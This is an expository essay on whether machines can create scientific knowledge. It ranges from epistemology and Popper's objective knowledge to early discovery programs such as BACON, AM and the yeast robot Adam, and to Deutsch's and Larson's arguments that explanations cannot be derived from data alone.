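# Whether machines can create knowledge, and whether any finite system could know everything

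## What it means to create knowledge, and to automate it

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. AlphaFold 2, a program from Google DeepMind, predicts the shape from the sequence of the chain. Channing and Ghosh (2025) point out in *AI for Scientific Discovery is a Social Problem* that a biologist who studies folding wants to know which interactions between amino acids keep the protein stable, so that she can choose sensible mutations. AlphaFold 2 doesn't explain why the protein has the shape it predicts, so she still has to find that out.

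The contrast raises two questions. The first is whether a machine can take over creating new knowledge, as distinct from making accurate predictions. The second is what it would take for a physical system to know everything, about one domain or the whole world, and whether a finite system could come close. Creating knowledge means producing a true or improved account of something when no person already has that account and no accessible record contains it. A student who proves a known theorem without help has learned a lot but has not created knowledge in this sense.

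### Two senses of "knowledge"

Philosophers have mostly treated knowledge as a state of a person. On the best-known analysis, someone knows a proposition if it is true, they believe it, and they are justified in believing it. The third condition is meant to exclude lucky guesses, such as a confident bet on tails that turns out right. Almost no epistemologist now thinks the three conditions are enough, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001, revised 2026). The Indian philosopher Dharmottara gave a counterexample around 770. People looking for water on a hot day see a mirage, walk to the spot, and find real water there under a rock. They had grounds for believing there was water there, but the belief was true only by luck. Most epistemologists still hold that each condition is necessary.

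Belief is the condition for knowledge that is difficult to apply to machines. In 1966 Colin Radford described a man, Albert, who takes a quiz on English history and gets many answers right, including the year Elizabeth I died, while thinking that he is only guessing. Radford concluded that Albert knows the date without believing it. Some critics reply that Albert has a tacit belief, and others that he does not know the date. The difficulty is greater for a language model that passes the same quiz because, unlike with Albert, people disagree about whether it can have beliefs at all.

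"Know" may also have a looser everyday sense. To find out how many students know that Vienna is the capital of Austria, a teacher counts the right answers and does not ask about justification. People who say a chatbot "knows" its capital cities are probably using the word in much this way, so their remark settles little about whether the chatbot has knowledge in a stricter sense.

The philosopher of science Karl Popper thought that the whole approach studied the wrong thing. In *Epistemology Without a Knowing Subject*, Popper (1968) separates knowledge as a state of mind from objective knowledge, by which he means problems, theories and arguments themselves. In one thought experiment, all machines and tools disappear, together with everything anyone has learned about making and using them, but the libraries survive and people can still learn from books. After much suffering, civilisation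 recovers. In a second, the libraries disappear too, and recovery takes many millennia. Nobody remembers the lost knowledge in either case, so the difference must lie in what the books contain.

The physicist David Deutsch works from the same idea. For both men, as Velthoven and Marcus (2024) describe their view in *Problems in AI, their roots in philosophy*, knowledge consists of the explanations that best solve the problems at hand. It grows by conjecture and criticism. Someone proposes a guess, which may come from anywhere, and people test it and argue against it.

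One of Popper's examples shows that whether a machine has created knowledge can depend on which sense of the word is meant. A computer calculates and prints books of logarithms to 50 decimal places. Libraries receive the books but find them too cumbersome to use, and no one ever looks at most of the figures. If knowledge is justified true belief, the computer does not know these logarithms, unless a computer of the 1960s can have beliefs. No person knows the unread ones either, so the books contain true statements that nobody knows. For Popper, each figure contains objective knowledge whether or not anyone reads it. Knowledge in this sense belongs to the product, so it does not matter whether the computer knows anything.

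Popper's sense of knowledge suits the question of automation better, since one can apply it without first settling whether machines have minds. But Popper's objective knowledge can be true or false, so a table full of misprints qualifies too, and criticism has to separate true from false, as the truth condition does in the other analysis. The logarithm example is also inconclusive, because the rule for calculating logarithms already fixed every figure in the tables, and it is debatable whether printing them created any knowledge or only wrote it out.

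*Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) distinguishes knowledge, which people can acquire from testimony, from understanding, which requires their own grasp of the matter. On this view, an archive of correct AI findings that no one can explain would miss what science is for. Popper would presumably still call the archive knowledge, since he writes that something is a book if someone *could* understand it, even if nobody ever does. But an archive that no possible reader could understand would seem to fall outside his definition as well.

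### Prediction, explanation and discovery

A prediction is a correct statement of what observers will find, whether or not the predictor knows why. An explanation is an account of what produces the observations, so it also applies to cases and interventions that nobody has seen yet. A table compiled from old records can predict tomorrow's high tide in one harbour. Newton's theory, in which the gravity of the Moon and the Sun raises the tides, can also predict the tides on a planet with two moons.

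Instrumentalists think the difference does not matter, because they regard a theory as a tool that needs no further explanation as long as it gives the right results. Popper and Deutsch reject this view. Velthoven and Marcus also argue that AI systems only do the calculating, and so cannot advance science by themselves. Their conclusion does not follow from the distinction alone. They would also have to show that a system cannot arrive at an explanation in the course of learning to predict.

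"Discovery" is a messier word, with uses that range from the single moment of insight to successful science in general, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Scientific Discovery*. Channing and Ghosh define discovery as generating new explanatory understanding. By that definition, a model that correctly forecasts how strongly a protein binds, but doesn't indicate which interactions are responsible, has not necessarily discovered anything. Duede and Friedman take nearly the opposite view in *Epistemic Gaps and the Attribution of (AI) Discovery*. For them, a discoverer is whoever or whatever reveals or bridges a gap in knowledge, even without understanding or competence in the field.

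Duede and Friedman's main example is Jocelyn Bell Burnell. In late 1967, as a second-year doctoral student, she noticed a recurring irregularity in the chart recordings of a new radio telescope. She called it "scruff" and could not explain it. She kept collecting data and told her supervisor, Antony Hewish, and the scruff turned out to be the first pulsar. Duede and Friedman compare her with the farmers who struck pieces of the Terracotta Army while digging a well in 1974, whom few would call its discoverers. They argue that if Bell Burnell discovered the pulsar without the expertise to interpret it, the lack of such expertise cannot disqualify a machine.

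The example does not fully support that conclusion, because Bell Burnell knew what the recorder's output normally looked like and judged that the odd part deserved more attention. A defender of the competence requirement could reply that this was exactly the competence the case called for. Still, the example shows that a discovery can come well before its explanation, so it is best to keep the two words apart. A new protein structure that experiments have confirmed is a discovery in any ordinary sense of the word. Even Battleday and Gershman (2024), who doubt in *Artificial intelligence for science* that current algorithms can do the harder part of science, grant that AI has contributed discoveries of this kind. The serious dispute is over whether machines can originate explanations.

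### Finding a hypothesis and justifying it

Reichenbach (1938) observed in *Experience and Prediction* that the way a mathematician finds a theorem differs from the way he presents it to the public. Actual thinking is vague and skips steps. Reichenbach thought epistemology should leave actual thinking to psychology and instead study a "rational reconstruction", a chain of steps that would justify the result. He named the two sides of this distinction the context of discovery and the context of justification. Later philosophers usually took the distinction to separate conceiving a theory from validating it, and many added that conceiving is a leap of intuition that philosophy can say nothing about. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Reichenbach's own version was more complicated.

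The distinction both supports and weakens the case that machines can create knowledge. If the merit of a hypothesis does not depend on where it came from, then a program's hypothesis deserves the same consideration as a person's, and even a poor source of guesses may be enough if the guesses are checked well. But if no rule leads to a new idea, it is hard to see what a programmer could write to produce one. William Whewell held a similar view in 1840. He divided discovery into a "happy thought", the work of binding the facts together under it, and verification, and he believed that one could give guidance for everything except the happy thought.

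A verifier is anything that accepts or rejects a proposed result, such as a proof checker, a software test, a laboratory experiment or a human judge. Duede and Friedman describe a very simple one, used in a search for a better rule for packing items of different sizes into as few bins as possible when the items arrive one at a time. A language model wrote candidate rules as short programs. A function called `evaluate()` then checked that every item had gone into a bin and that no bin was over capacity, and gave valid packings higher scores for using fewer bins. The system stored the working rules and put high-scoring ones back into the model's prompt, for roughly a million rounds. It ended with a rule that nobody had considered, which packs items tightly but avoids leaving gaps too small to use.

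In a fuller version of the cycle, the system also retrains on the results that pass. *NOVA* (2026), a theoretical paper on the limits of such methods, describes this version as the emerging standard for discovery by AI. The method is attractive in the packing case because counting bins is quick and exact, but the count is the same whether or not anyone can say why the rule works. No comparable function exists for judging an explanation of why proteins fold, so people have to run experiments and argue about what the results mean.

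### How much of the work a machine does

"Automated" can describe anything from a literature search to a robot that picks its own experiments. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, sorts these systems into four classes that partly overlap.

| Class | What the system does | Example | What people still settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific assistant | Helps with particular activities under close direction | Programs for literature search, data analysis or prediction | The question, the inputs and the conclusions |
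| Agentic system | Plans and carries out computational research in many steps | Robin, which proposes hypotheses and experiments in biology | The objective, the data and the tools |
| Self-driving laboratory | Selects, runs and analyses physical experiments in a closed loop | Eve, a robot for early drug discovery | The assays and the target |
| AI Scientist | Forms hypotheses, tests them by experiment and revises its theories | Adam, a robot that studied yeast genes | The domain and the range of possible hypotheses |

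King was the first author of the papers on Adam, so he is hardly a neutral judge of its place in the last row, but his criteria are strict. He does not count a predictor as an AI Scientist merely because its predictions are valuable. His criteria exclude AlphaFold because people gave it the problem, the form of the inputs and outputs, the training data and the measure of success.

He also grades autonomy from 0 to 5. At level 0 the program is an ordinary tool. At level 3 it runs a closed loop of experiments on a question that people have set. At level 4 it forms its own subsidiary questions within a broad domain, and at level 5 it identifies important problems and creates new concepts without human intervention in the discovery process. The scale measures only independence, so a level 3 system could make an important discovery while a level 5 system produced trivial or mistaken work.

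A more useful question about knowledge creation is which stages of the work a machine has taken over. The work has five stages: choosing the problem, choosing the terms in which to state it, proposing an answer, testing the answer, and interpreting the result. In protein structure prediction, a recurring community contest had made the problem a shared target. Scientists had also fixed the terms. The input was a sequence, the output was a three-dimensional structure, and predictions were scored by their distance from the true structure. The program proposed answers, which were tested against experimentally determined structures, and biologists interpreted the results.

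Battleday and Gershman call this arrangement the "easy problem" of science because everyone knows from the start what to optimise, even if the engineering is hard. The "hard problem" is to come up with the problem itself, including its terms. Their best illustration is the chemistry of the 1770s. Metals such as lead gain weight when slowly heated, which made no sense under the prevailing theory that something leaves the metal. Most chemists in continental Europe did not think air could enter into chemical combinations, so they did not routinely measure it. Antoine Lavoisier included air among the things chemistry had to account for, which made it a possible source of the added weight. Calculation in the old terms could not have found this answer, because they did not allow for air combining with the metal. Scientists also go back and forth between the stages, and often learn only from a failed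 theory that they had posed the wrong question.

In 2024 Battleday and Gershman judged the hard problem to be beyond current algorithms. King, writing in 2026, is far more hopeful about automation but still finds that present systems work in domains people chose, and rarely rebuild their own concepts or decide which problems are important. *Quo Vadis?* (2026), a survey of AI in research, also reports a gap between solving well-defined problems and making discoveries that change how scientists see their field. These judgements are about existing systems and don't settle whether machines could close the gap in principle.

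For most of history, at least one person understood each discovery when it was made. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) warns that machines may now make discoveries that no one understands. Someone would then have to translate the findings into terms that human scientists can recognise and use.

Omniscience would also require knowing every truth. A machine could carry out all five stages and keep making discoveries forever, and still miss some truths.

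## Early programs that followed rules of discovery

Before machine learning, a programmer who wanted a computer to take over a stage of research had to write down how to do it. The first attempts at automated discovery therefore raised an old philosophical question about whether anyone could write down a method of discovery.

Three founders of modern science, Francis Bacon, René Descartes and Isaac Newton, claimed to have step-by-step procedures for generating new truths, according to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Discovery, logic of* (1998). To find the nature of heat by Bacon's procedure, an investigator makes tables of cases where heat is present, similar cases where it is absent, and cases where it varies by degree, and then rules out every candidate that does not fit them. Alai's *A.I., Scientific Discovery and Realism* explains that Bacon wanted discovery to depend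 very little on human skill. But such tables only connect factors that the investigator already knows about. They might show that heat goes with motion, but they would not suggest atoms or gravitation to someone who had never thought of them.

Karl Popper denied that there was any logical method of discovery. In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* he confined logic to the testing of theories. Herbert Simon, a Nobel laureate in economics and a founder of artificial intelligence, responded in *Does Scientific Discovery Have a Logic?* (1973). Simon opens the paper by remarking that it is unusual for an author to disclaim the subject of his title, as Popper does less than a tenth of the way through the book.

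Both positions have problems. People honour Newton and Lavoisier as exceptionally rational, which suggests that they had a method. But if they were following rules, Alai asks, why can't everyone learn those rules and become a great scientist, and why can't researchers schedule a cure for cancer?

### Discovery as search

Simon argued that discovery is ordinary problem solving, which is mostly search. *Scientific Discovery as Problem Solving* (Simon, Langley and Bradshaw, 1981) distinguishes strong methods from weak ones. A strong method, such as the quadratic formula, uses detailed knowledge of one kind of problem. A weak method needs little such knowledge, so it works almost anywhere. The solver produces a candidate, tests it, and uses the result to choose the next one, guided by rules of thumb called heuristics. Nobody has a strong method yet for a new area of research, so even a great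 scientist has to search much as a novice does, trying many candidates that fail.

On Simon's account, rules of discovery are heuristics, which improve the odds of finding an answer without guaranteeing one. Such rules can therefore exist even if no one can schedule a cure for cancer. This may not contradict Popper, who denied only that there is a *logical* method of having ideas, because a heuristic is not a rule of logic. But Popper left the origin of ideas to psychology, as if philosophy had nothing to learn from it. If Simon was right, one can describe that origin in general terms and program part of it.

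### BACON and Kepler's third law

Langley, Simon and their co-workers wrote BACON, a series of programs named after Francis Bacon, to try the idea out on real scientific laws. One of these was Kepler's third law, which relates a planet's distance from the Sun to its period, the time it takes to complete an orbit. The fourth version, BACON.4, needs only three rules to find it:

- If a quantity has the same value in every row of the data, record that as a law.
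- If two quantities rise together, divide one by the other.
- If one quantity rises as another falls, multiply them.

The program adds each ratio or product as a new column and applies the same rules to it as to the original measurements. The table shows the calculation for three planets, with distance D in multiples of the Earth's distance and period P in years.

| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
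|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.387 | 0.241 | 1.606 | 0.621 | 0.998 |
| Earth | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Jupiter | 5.203 | 11.86 | 0.439 | 2.283 | 1.001 |

A planet's distance D and period P rise together, so the program computes D/P. This ratio falls from 1.606 to 0.439 as D rises, so the program multiplies it by D to get D²/P. D²/P rises from 0.621 to 2.283 while D/P falls, so the program multiplies the two. The product, D³/P², is within about 0.2 per cent of 1 for every planet. The cube of the distance is therefore proportional to the square of the period, which is Kepler's law. When Simon and colleagues ran the program on six planets, with periods in days, the constant was 7.50 millionths for all six.

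BACON.4 needed some tolerance to treat 0.998 and 1.001 as the same number. It could ignore small measurement errors but could not cope with large ones, and it could not withdraw a generalisation that was too broad.

For laws with more variables, BACON.4 works in layers. With one mole of gas at a temperature of 300, it varies the pressure and finds that pressure times volume is always 2,496. It then treats that result as a single data point, varies the temperature, and finds that pressure times volume divided by temperature is always 8.32. Finally, it varies the amount of gas and obtains the full ideal gas law.

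BACON.4 can also introduce a property that nobody has measured. Suppose a spring joins two blocks, and someone stretches it, lets go and records how fast each block accelerates. With block A on one side and B, C, D or E on the other, the ratios of the accelerations are 1.20, 0.80, 1.60 and 1.80. The program stores these as a new property of B, C, D and E. When B takes A's place, the ratios for C, D and E are 0.667, 1.33 and 1.50, which are all 0.833 times the stored numbers. After more pairs, the program finds that the ratio for any two blocks is one stored number divided by the other, and physicists call this stored property mass.

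Simon and colleagues suggest that a law becomes more explanatory when it introduces a property like this. Alai objects that this is like explaining why opium makes people sleep by saying that it has a sleep-inducing power. The comparison is a little unfair, because one trial of a new block against A is enough to predict how it will behave with every other block. But the program has no account of what mass is, or of anything else that depends on it. The program also works out that oxygen weighs 16 times as much as hydrogen, but Simon and colleagues concede that it has not discovered atomic theory.

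### The choice of variables

In 1992 the cognitive scientists David Chalmers, Robert French and Douglas Hofstadter objected that BACON's programmers had benefited from hindsight when they gave the program only distance and period. Kepler had many kinds of data, which he could have interpreted in many ways, so choosing those two quantities was a large part of the work. The three also rejected the idea that a separate module could prepare the data for a program like BACON. In their view, people work out how to represent a situation while they reason about it, so the two tasks cannot be separated.

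STAHL, another program from Simon's group, strengthens this objection. It takes descriptions of chemical reactions and infers what the substances are made of. According to Alai, when the descriptions followed the old theory that burning releases a substance called phlogiston, STAHL concluded that charcoal consists of phlogiston and ash. When they followed the oxygen theory, it arrived at the compositions that chemists accept today. The program's rules were the same in both cases, and the difference came from how people had described the reactions. From one set of results from 1773, STAHL even concluded that mercury was a component of itself. Chemists of the time met some of the same puzzles, but STAHL could not redescribe the reactions as Lavoisier did.

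The defenders' best evidence is *Laboratory Replication of Scientific Discovery Processes*, in which Qin and Simon gave 14 people the planetary figures without telling them what the numbers measured. Four found Kepler's law and a fifth came very close. The successful subjects had roughly the intelligence needed to do well at a good university, and Qin and Simon found no "creative" process in their recordings beyond ordinary problem solving. This is decent evidence that going from the table to the law takes no special gift, but it does not answer Chalmers, French and Hofstadter, because the experimenters had also chosen the two columns.

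Simon and colleagues had anticipated a broader version of the complaint. Until a program finds something wholly new, they wrote, a critic can always say that its programmers put the knowledge in. They knew of no formal way to settle this, so they inspected BACON for assumptions tailored to particular cases and judged it reasonably free of them. Its rules are general, since they also recover Ohm's law of electrical current and Snell's law of refraction. But a program with general rules can still succeed because of the data someone chose for it. Defenders of the search account add that scientists also use the same weak methods to search for good problems, instruments and representations. They may be right about scientists, but BACON did not search for any of these.

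Downes (1990), in *Herbert Simon's Computational Models of Scientific Discovery*, argues that Simon's claims about how discovery works lack evidence and ignore its social side. Kepler, for instance, relied heavily on observations that the astronomer Tycho Brahe and his assistants had spent many years collecting.

### Programs that looked for something new

BACON created no new knowledge, because every law it found was already in the textbooks. The philosopher Donald Gillies, whose criticism Alai discusses, contrasts it with programs that worked on unsolved problems. One of these was DENDRAL, which a team at Stanford began in 1965. A mass spectrometer breaks a compound into charged fragments and records their masses as a spectrum, from which DENDRAL inferred the molecule's structure. Unlike BACON, it relied on extensive specialist knowledge. Its extension, Meta-DENDRAL, used examples to learn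 rules for reading the spectra, and King counts it among the first important machine-learning systems.

In 1991 a program called GOLEM found new rules for predicting which parts of a protein chain coil into a helix. One of them sets conditions on seven neighbouring amino acids. Gillies calls such rules new laws of nature, but concedes that they fail in about 20 per cent of cases. Alai suspects that they are only correlations. The rules were useful, but they explain very little about why the chain coils.

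Douglas Lenat's program AM, from the 1970s, had the much vaguer goal of finding interesting concepts in mathematics. Lenat supplied about 115 concepts from set theory and hundreds of rules for making new ones and scoring how interesting they were. One rule narrowed a concept if examples of it were too easy to find, and another broadened it if they were too hard to find. The program always worked next on the task with the highest score. Simon and colleagues report that after about an hour of computing, it had reached the natural numbers, the four operations of arithmetic and the primes. It also produced the conjecture that every even number is the sum of two primes, which the mathematician Christian Goldbach had proposed in the eighteenth century.

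AM could not prove its conjectures. It also arrived at numbers with unusually many factors for their size, which Srinivasa Ramanujan had already studied. These had seemed to be its first discovery beyond the published literature.

AM then stalled. The usual explanation is that its rules suited sets and elementary arithmetic, and that it could add concepts but not rules for handling them. Lenat's EURISKO could also modify its own rules, but it still built them largely from a vocabulary he had supplied. According to King, no one has yet solved the underlying problem of how a machine could invent concepts that its designers never specified.

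In 1986, the information scientist Don Swanson showed that new hypotheses could also come from combining published findings. Some medical papers reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous. Others reported that blood is abnormally viscous in Raynaud's syndrome, in which the fingers and toes lose circulation in the cold. No paper connected fish oil with Raynaud's, so Swanson proposed it as a treatment. A computer can look for the same pattern, in which one set of papers links A to B, another links B to C, and none links A to C. The result is only a hypothesis, which someone still has to test on patients.

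### Adam

*Scientific Discovery as Heuristic Search* (1976), a draft from the AM project, suggested extending AM's approach to any empirical science that a computer could simulate. Living cells were far too complicated to simulate, so a program that studied them would need to run real experiments. According to King, Jan Żytkow and colleagues first connected an AI system directly to laboratory equipment in 1990. King's own group built Adam, a robot that went further by using experiments to test its hypotheses.

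Adam studied baker's yeast, and in particular its "orphan" enzymes. Biologists believe that yeast has these enzymes because the reactions they speed up seem to take place in the cell, but do not know which genes encode them. King, Rowland, Oliver and colleagues (2009), in *The Automation of Science*, describe a cycle with four main steps:

1. Adam proposes that a particular gene encodes an orphan enzyme. It draws on databases of genes and proteins and on a logical model of yeast metabolism, which covers about 1,200 genes and 800 metabolites (the small molecules that the reactions consume and produce).
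2. It deduces a testable consequence. If the hypothesis is right, yeast without the gene should respond differently from normal yeast to certain added metabolites.
3. Robot arms take both strains from a freezer and grow them with the chosen metabolites. Each experiment lasts up to five days, and the machine measures the density of the cells at least every half hour.
4. Software compares the growth curves and calculates how often randomly relabelled samples would separate as clearly. Adam then revises the probability of the hypothesis and chooses what to test next.

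The machine could start more than a thousand such experiments a day. It tested 20 hypotheses about 13 orphan enzymes in all, and took more than 6.6 million measurements. The team then checked the 20 genes against the scientific literature, with these results:

| Outcome | Hypotheses |
|---|---|
| No earlier evidence, and Adam's experiments supported it | 12 |
| The literature already contained strong evidence for it | 6 |
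| Possibly wrong, because another known function of the gene could explain the growth | 1 |
| No earlier evidence, and the experiments gave no significant support | 1 |

The six known cases arose because Adam's database was incomplete. They show how well the method detects a gene when the answer is known, and it gave a significant result for five of the six. For the 12 new hypotheses, the threshold was a probability below 0.05 that chance alone would separate the curves so well. With 20 tests, one would expect about one false success at that threshold, but for eight of the 12 the probability was 0.0005 or less.

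Growth is still indirect evidence, because it can show that a gene matters to the cell without showing which reaction its protein carries out. The team therefore purified the proteins from Adam's three candidate genes for one enzyme, which fungi use to make the amino acid lysine, and tested them by hand. All three carried out the reaction, and the finding may have solved a 50-year-old puzzle. One of the three genes was among the six already in the literature, so the direct tests confirm two of the 12 new hypotheses, and the other ten rest on growth curves.

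People did much of the work around the cycle. The University of Cambridge reports that two of its biologists helped build the model of metabolism and designed the basic format of the experiments, including the growth conditions. They later worked out why human scientists had missed the genes. Part of the reason is that yeast has duplicate genes with overlapping functions, so the cell can often function when one is missing.

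King and colleagues accept that Adam's knowledge is "of a modest kind" and consider the objection that it was already implicit in how they set up the problem. The objection has some force against the hypotheses, which came from a model and databases that people had assembled, but less against the results, since the yeast could have grown in a way that counted against a hypothesis.

King's next robot, Eve, looked for drugs against diseases such as malaria. Adam had tested explicit hypotheses about genes, while Eve used the results of each round of screening to choose which compounds to try next. King regards Eve as the direct ancestor of today's self-driving laboratories.

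### The stages these programs automated

All these programs automated at least part of proposing an answer, but automated testing came later. BACON checked its formulas only against the table it already had, and AM could try out a conjecture on examples but not prove it. Adam and Eve designed and ran new experiments, which is a much harder kind of test. Adam also interpreted its results, but only to determine whether the growth curves supported a hypothesis. Its builders had to work out what the findings meant for yeast biology.

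*Quo Vadis?* classes the early symbolic systems as auxiliary because human scientists wrote all their rules. That reason is weak on its own, since writing Adam's rules did not tell anyone which genes encoded the enzymes. A better reason is that people had chosen the problem and most of the terms. AM came closest to choosing its own problems, but it ranked them by Lenat's measures of interest. BACON introduced "mass" as a new term, but could define it only from the accelerations it received. Adam had even less freedom, because all its hypotheses had the form "this gene encodes this enzyme". If an orphan reaction did not take place in yeast, Adam could have rejected one gene after another without ever proposing that the reaction was absent.

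## The argument that explanations cannot be derived from data

Adam could only propose hypotheses in a form that its builders had written down. Machine learning seems to remove that limit, because a learning program finds patterns in data without anyone supplying the rules. Popper and Deutsch would not expect this to be enough, because they think explanations never come from data, whether the learner is a person or a machine. Put together from their work and from Velthoven and Marcus, who apply it to machine learning, the argument has six premises and a conclusion:

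1. Any finite set of data fits many theories, which disagree about cases nobody has observed.
2. No procedure can therefore extract the right theory from the data alone.
3. Explanatory knowledge grows by conjecture and criticism instead.
4. Good explanations, the ones that survive criticism, are hard to vary: changing their details spoils them.
5. Making such explanations takes a creativity that nobody can yet specify, so nobody can program it.
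6. Present machine learning only adjusts a model to data, using a measure of success that people have fixed.
7. Present machine learning therefore does not create explanatory knowledge.

### Why Deutsch thinks a machine could do it

Deutsch has no doubt that some machine could create knowledge. The subtitle of *Creative Blocks*, his 2012 essay for the magazine *Aeon*, states that the laws of physics imply that artificial intelligence must be possible. He reasons that a universal computer with enough time and memory can simulate any physical process to any desired accuracy. A brain is a physical object, so some program could do whatever a brain does when a person has a new idea. He calls such a program an artificial general intelligence (AGI). *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*, a critical commentary on the forum LessWrong, quotes his claim to have proved the simulation principle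 in the 1980s using the quantum theory of computation. The proof holds only if the physics behind it is correct, but known physics gives no reason to treat the brain as an exception.

Deutsch also calls people "universal explainers", meaning they can explain anything that has an explanation. In an interview, the host of the Dwarkesh Podcast objected that more than a fifth of adults in an American literacy survey could not do tasks such as totalling a bank deposit slip, and asked whether they could all have created the theory of quantum computing. *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (Deutsch, 2019) argues that any universal computer can emulate any other, so a human brain can think whatever an AGI can, given enough time and memory.

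But a computer that only plays chess is universal in the same sense. Deutsch himself says in Sana's podcast interview *David Deutsch* that brains, chess engines and language models are equal as hardware and differ only in their programs. Universal hardware therefore can't show that the human program can explain everything. Deutsch also argues that believing in a realm nobody could ever understand is like believing in the supernatural. That seems too quick, since a dog will never understand calculus, and calculus isn't supernatural. Even if he is right, a universal explainer could explain any given thing without ever having explained everything.

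### Why the data do not pick the theory

If every pair of points marked on a circle is joined by a straight line, the lines cut the disc into pieces. One point gives 1 piece, and two, three, four and five points give 2, 4, 8 and 16. Six points give at most 31 pieces, although the obvious rule, that the number doubles with each added point, gives 32.

The correct rule comes from thinking about what produces the pieces. The disc starts as one piece. Each line adds a piece, and so does each crossing of two lines, if no three lines cross at the same spot. Six points give 15 lines and 15 crossings, so there are 1 + 15 + 15 = 31 pieces. The first five counts fit both this rule and the doubling rule, along with infinitely many others, so premise 1 holds.

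Velthoven and Marcus describe the same problem in machine learning. If a model trains on photographs in which the dogs nearly always sit on grass, it may treat a green background as the sign of a dog, and nothing in those photographs shows that this rule is wrong.

Premise 2 follows as long as it keeps the word "alone". Bayesians, who treat learning as the revision of probabilities, reply that no sensible learner uses data alone. Each hypothesis starts with a prior probability, and the learner multiplies it by the probability of the data if that hypothesis is true. For two hypotheses A and B, the result is:

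P(A given the data) / P(B given the data) = [P(data given A) / P(data given B)] × [P(A) / P(B)]

If A and B fit the data equally well, the first ratio on the right is 1 and the priors decide between them. Many Bayesians favour simple hypotheses. One way is to write each hypothesis as a string of binary digits and halve its prior for every extra digit. A hypothesis ten digits longer than another then starts out 1,024 times less probable. After five points on the circle, a learner with this preference would probably choose doubling, the wrong rule. It would drop that rule after counting 31 regions for six points, because doubling gives that count a probability of zero. The preference makes learning possible but does not guarantee the right answer at any particular stage.

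Popper rejected even the claim that evidence makes a theory more probable. As Velthoven and Marcus present his view, seeing another white swan does not raise the probability that all swans are white. But in simple cases it does. Suppose the only two possibilities are that all swans are white and that half of them are. Each white swan picked at random doubles the odds in favour of the first, so ten of them multiply the odds by 1,024. Popper could avoid this result only by giving the universal law a prior probability of zero, which no evidence can raise. He did argue in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* that a universal law has zero probability in an infinite universe, but a Bayesian need not start with that prior.

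Velthoven and Marcus add an argument from the podcaster Brett Hall. "All swans are white" is logically equivalent to "everything that isn't white isn't a swan", so if a white swan supports the law, a red pen should support it too. Bayesians can accept this odd result because so few non-white things would be swans even if the law were false that finding one red pen supports it only negligibly.

Deutsch's own objection is harder to answer. He points out that Bayesian updating can adjust existing guesses or choose among them but can't produce a new one. The formula does need a list of hypotheses to work on. In theory the list could contain every possible program, as it does in Solomonoff induction, an ideal method that no computer can carry out in full. For a real neural network, the list consists of everything the network could compute with some setting of its internal numbers. That list is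 so long that a hypothesis being on it means very little, just as someone still has to write a novel even though its text is on the list of all possible strings of letters.

The Bayesian reply therefore accounts for choosing between hypotheses better than for finding them. A preference for simplicity can rank two rules once somebody has thought of both.

### Explanations that are hard to vary

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), Deutsch compares two accounts of the seasons. One is a Greek myth in which Hades, the god of the underworld, abducts Persephone, the goddess of spring. Her mother Demeter, the goddess of agriculture, obtains her release, but Persephone has eaten a magic seed that forces her to return every year. Whenever she is away, Demeter grieves and makes the world cold and barren.

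In the modern account, the Earth's axis is tilted relative to its orbit and keeps pointing the same way in space, so each hemisphere leans towards the Sun for half the year and away for the other half. When a hemisphere leans away, sunlight reaches it at a lower angle and spreads over more ground. Light arriving from 30 degrees above the horizon covers twice the area it would from directly overhead, so each square metre gets half as much heat.

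The myth is testable, because it implies that winter comes everywhere at once. A Greek who visited Australia in January would have found that it doesn't. But he could have repaired the story by saying that Demeter's cold drives the warmth to the far side of the world. He could also have replaced the seed with a contract, or the grief with anger, and explained winter just as well. Nobody could repair the tilt account so easily. If both hemispheres had summer in the same months, the account would be wrong, because one cannot lean towards the Sun unless the other leans away. The tilt also explains why the seasons are weak near the equator.

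This standard improves on testability, because a person can keep changing an easily varied explanation after each failed test. It also lets people criticize explanations before any experiment, by rejecting those whose details do not help explain anything.

Bayesians can reproduce some of this, because a vague theory has to divide its probability among the many outcomes it fits. Suppose four patterns of seasons are possible, and the myth fits all of them equally well. The myth then gives each pattern a probability of 1/4, while the tilt theory gives one pattern a probability of 1. When observers find that pattern, the odds shift by a factor of four towards the tilt theory.

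Yet a calendar that lists the average temperature for every month is at least as definite as the explanation of the seasons by the Earth's tilt, and it explains nothing. Deutsch wants each detail of an explanation to help account for what happens, but he gives no formula for measuring this. People can apply the standard case by case, although they may disagree about whether a detail helps. A programmer building the standard into a verifier would first have to decide what to count.

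### Abduction and the missing specification

Erik Larson, a computer scientist, reaches a similar conclusion in *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) by way of logic. He relies on a distinction by the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who illustrated it with a bag of beans:

| Inference | Starting points | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction | All the beans in this bag are white. These beans are from this bag. | These beans are white. |
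| Induction | These beans are from this bag. These beans are white. | All the beans in this bag are white. |
| Abduction | All the beans in this bag are white. These beans are white. | These beans are from this bag. |

Abduction means inferring a hypothesis that would explain an observation. The white beans might have come from anywhere, so the conclusion is only a guess worth checking. Larson argues that early AI programs used deduction, that machine learning uses induction, and that no combination of the two yields abduction. He also claims that nobody knows how to program abduction.

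Taken literally, Larson's claim is too strong. The programs DENDRAL and Adam both inferred hypotheses, though each chose from a range that people had laid out. His claim is more plausible for hypotheses that need a new idea, as when Lavoisier proposed that metals combine with part of the air. Larson also wrote before chatbots became common. They readily suggest several reasons why a street might be wet, but that doesn't show whether they can suggest a good explanation for something that has puzzled scientists.

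Deutsch argues that nobody can say in advance what creativity should produce. Adding 357 to 753 has one right answer, and a program can be written to produce it. A gardener, however, works out what the garden should become while gardening. In the LessWrong discussion of *Creative Blocks*, one reader replied that creativity must still be some kind of search, which experience makes more efficient. Simon had said much the same. Deutsch partly agrees, since he describes the quest for understanding as a search through a space of ideas far too large to cover. But he adds that the objectives are also ideas, which people revise as they go, so nobody can fix them beforehand.

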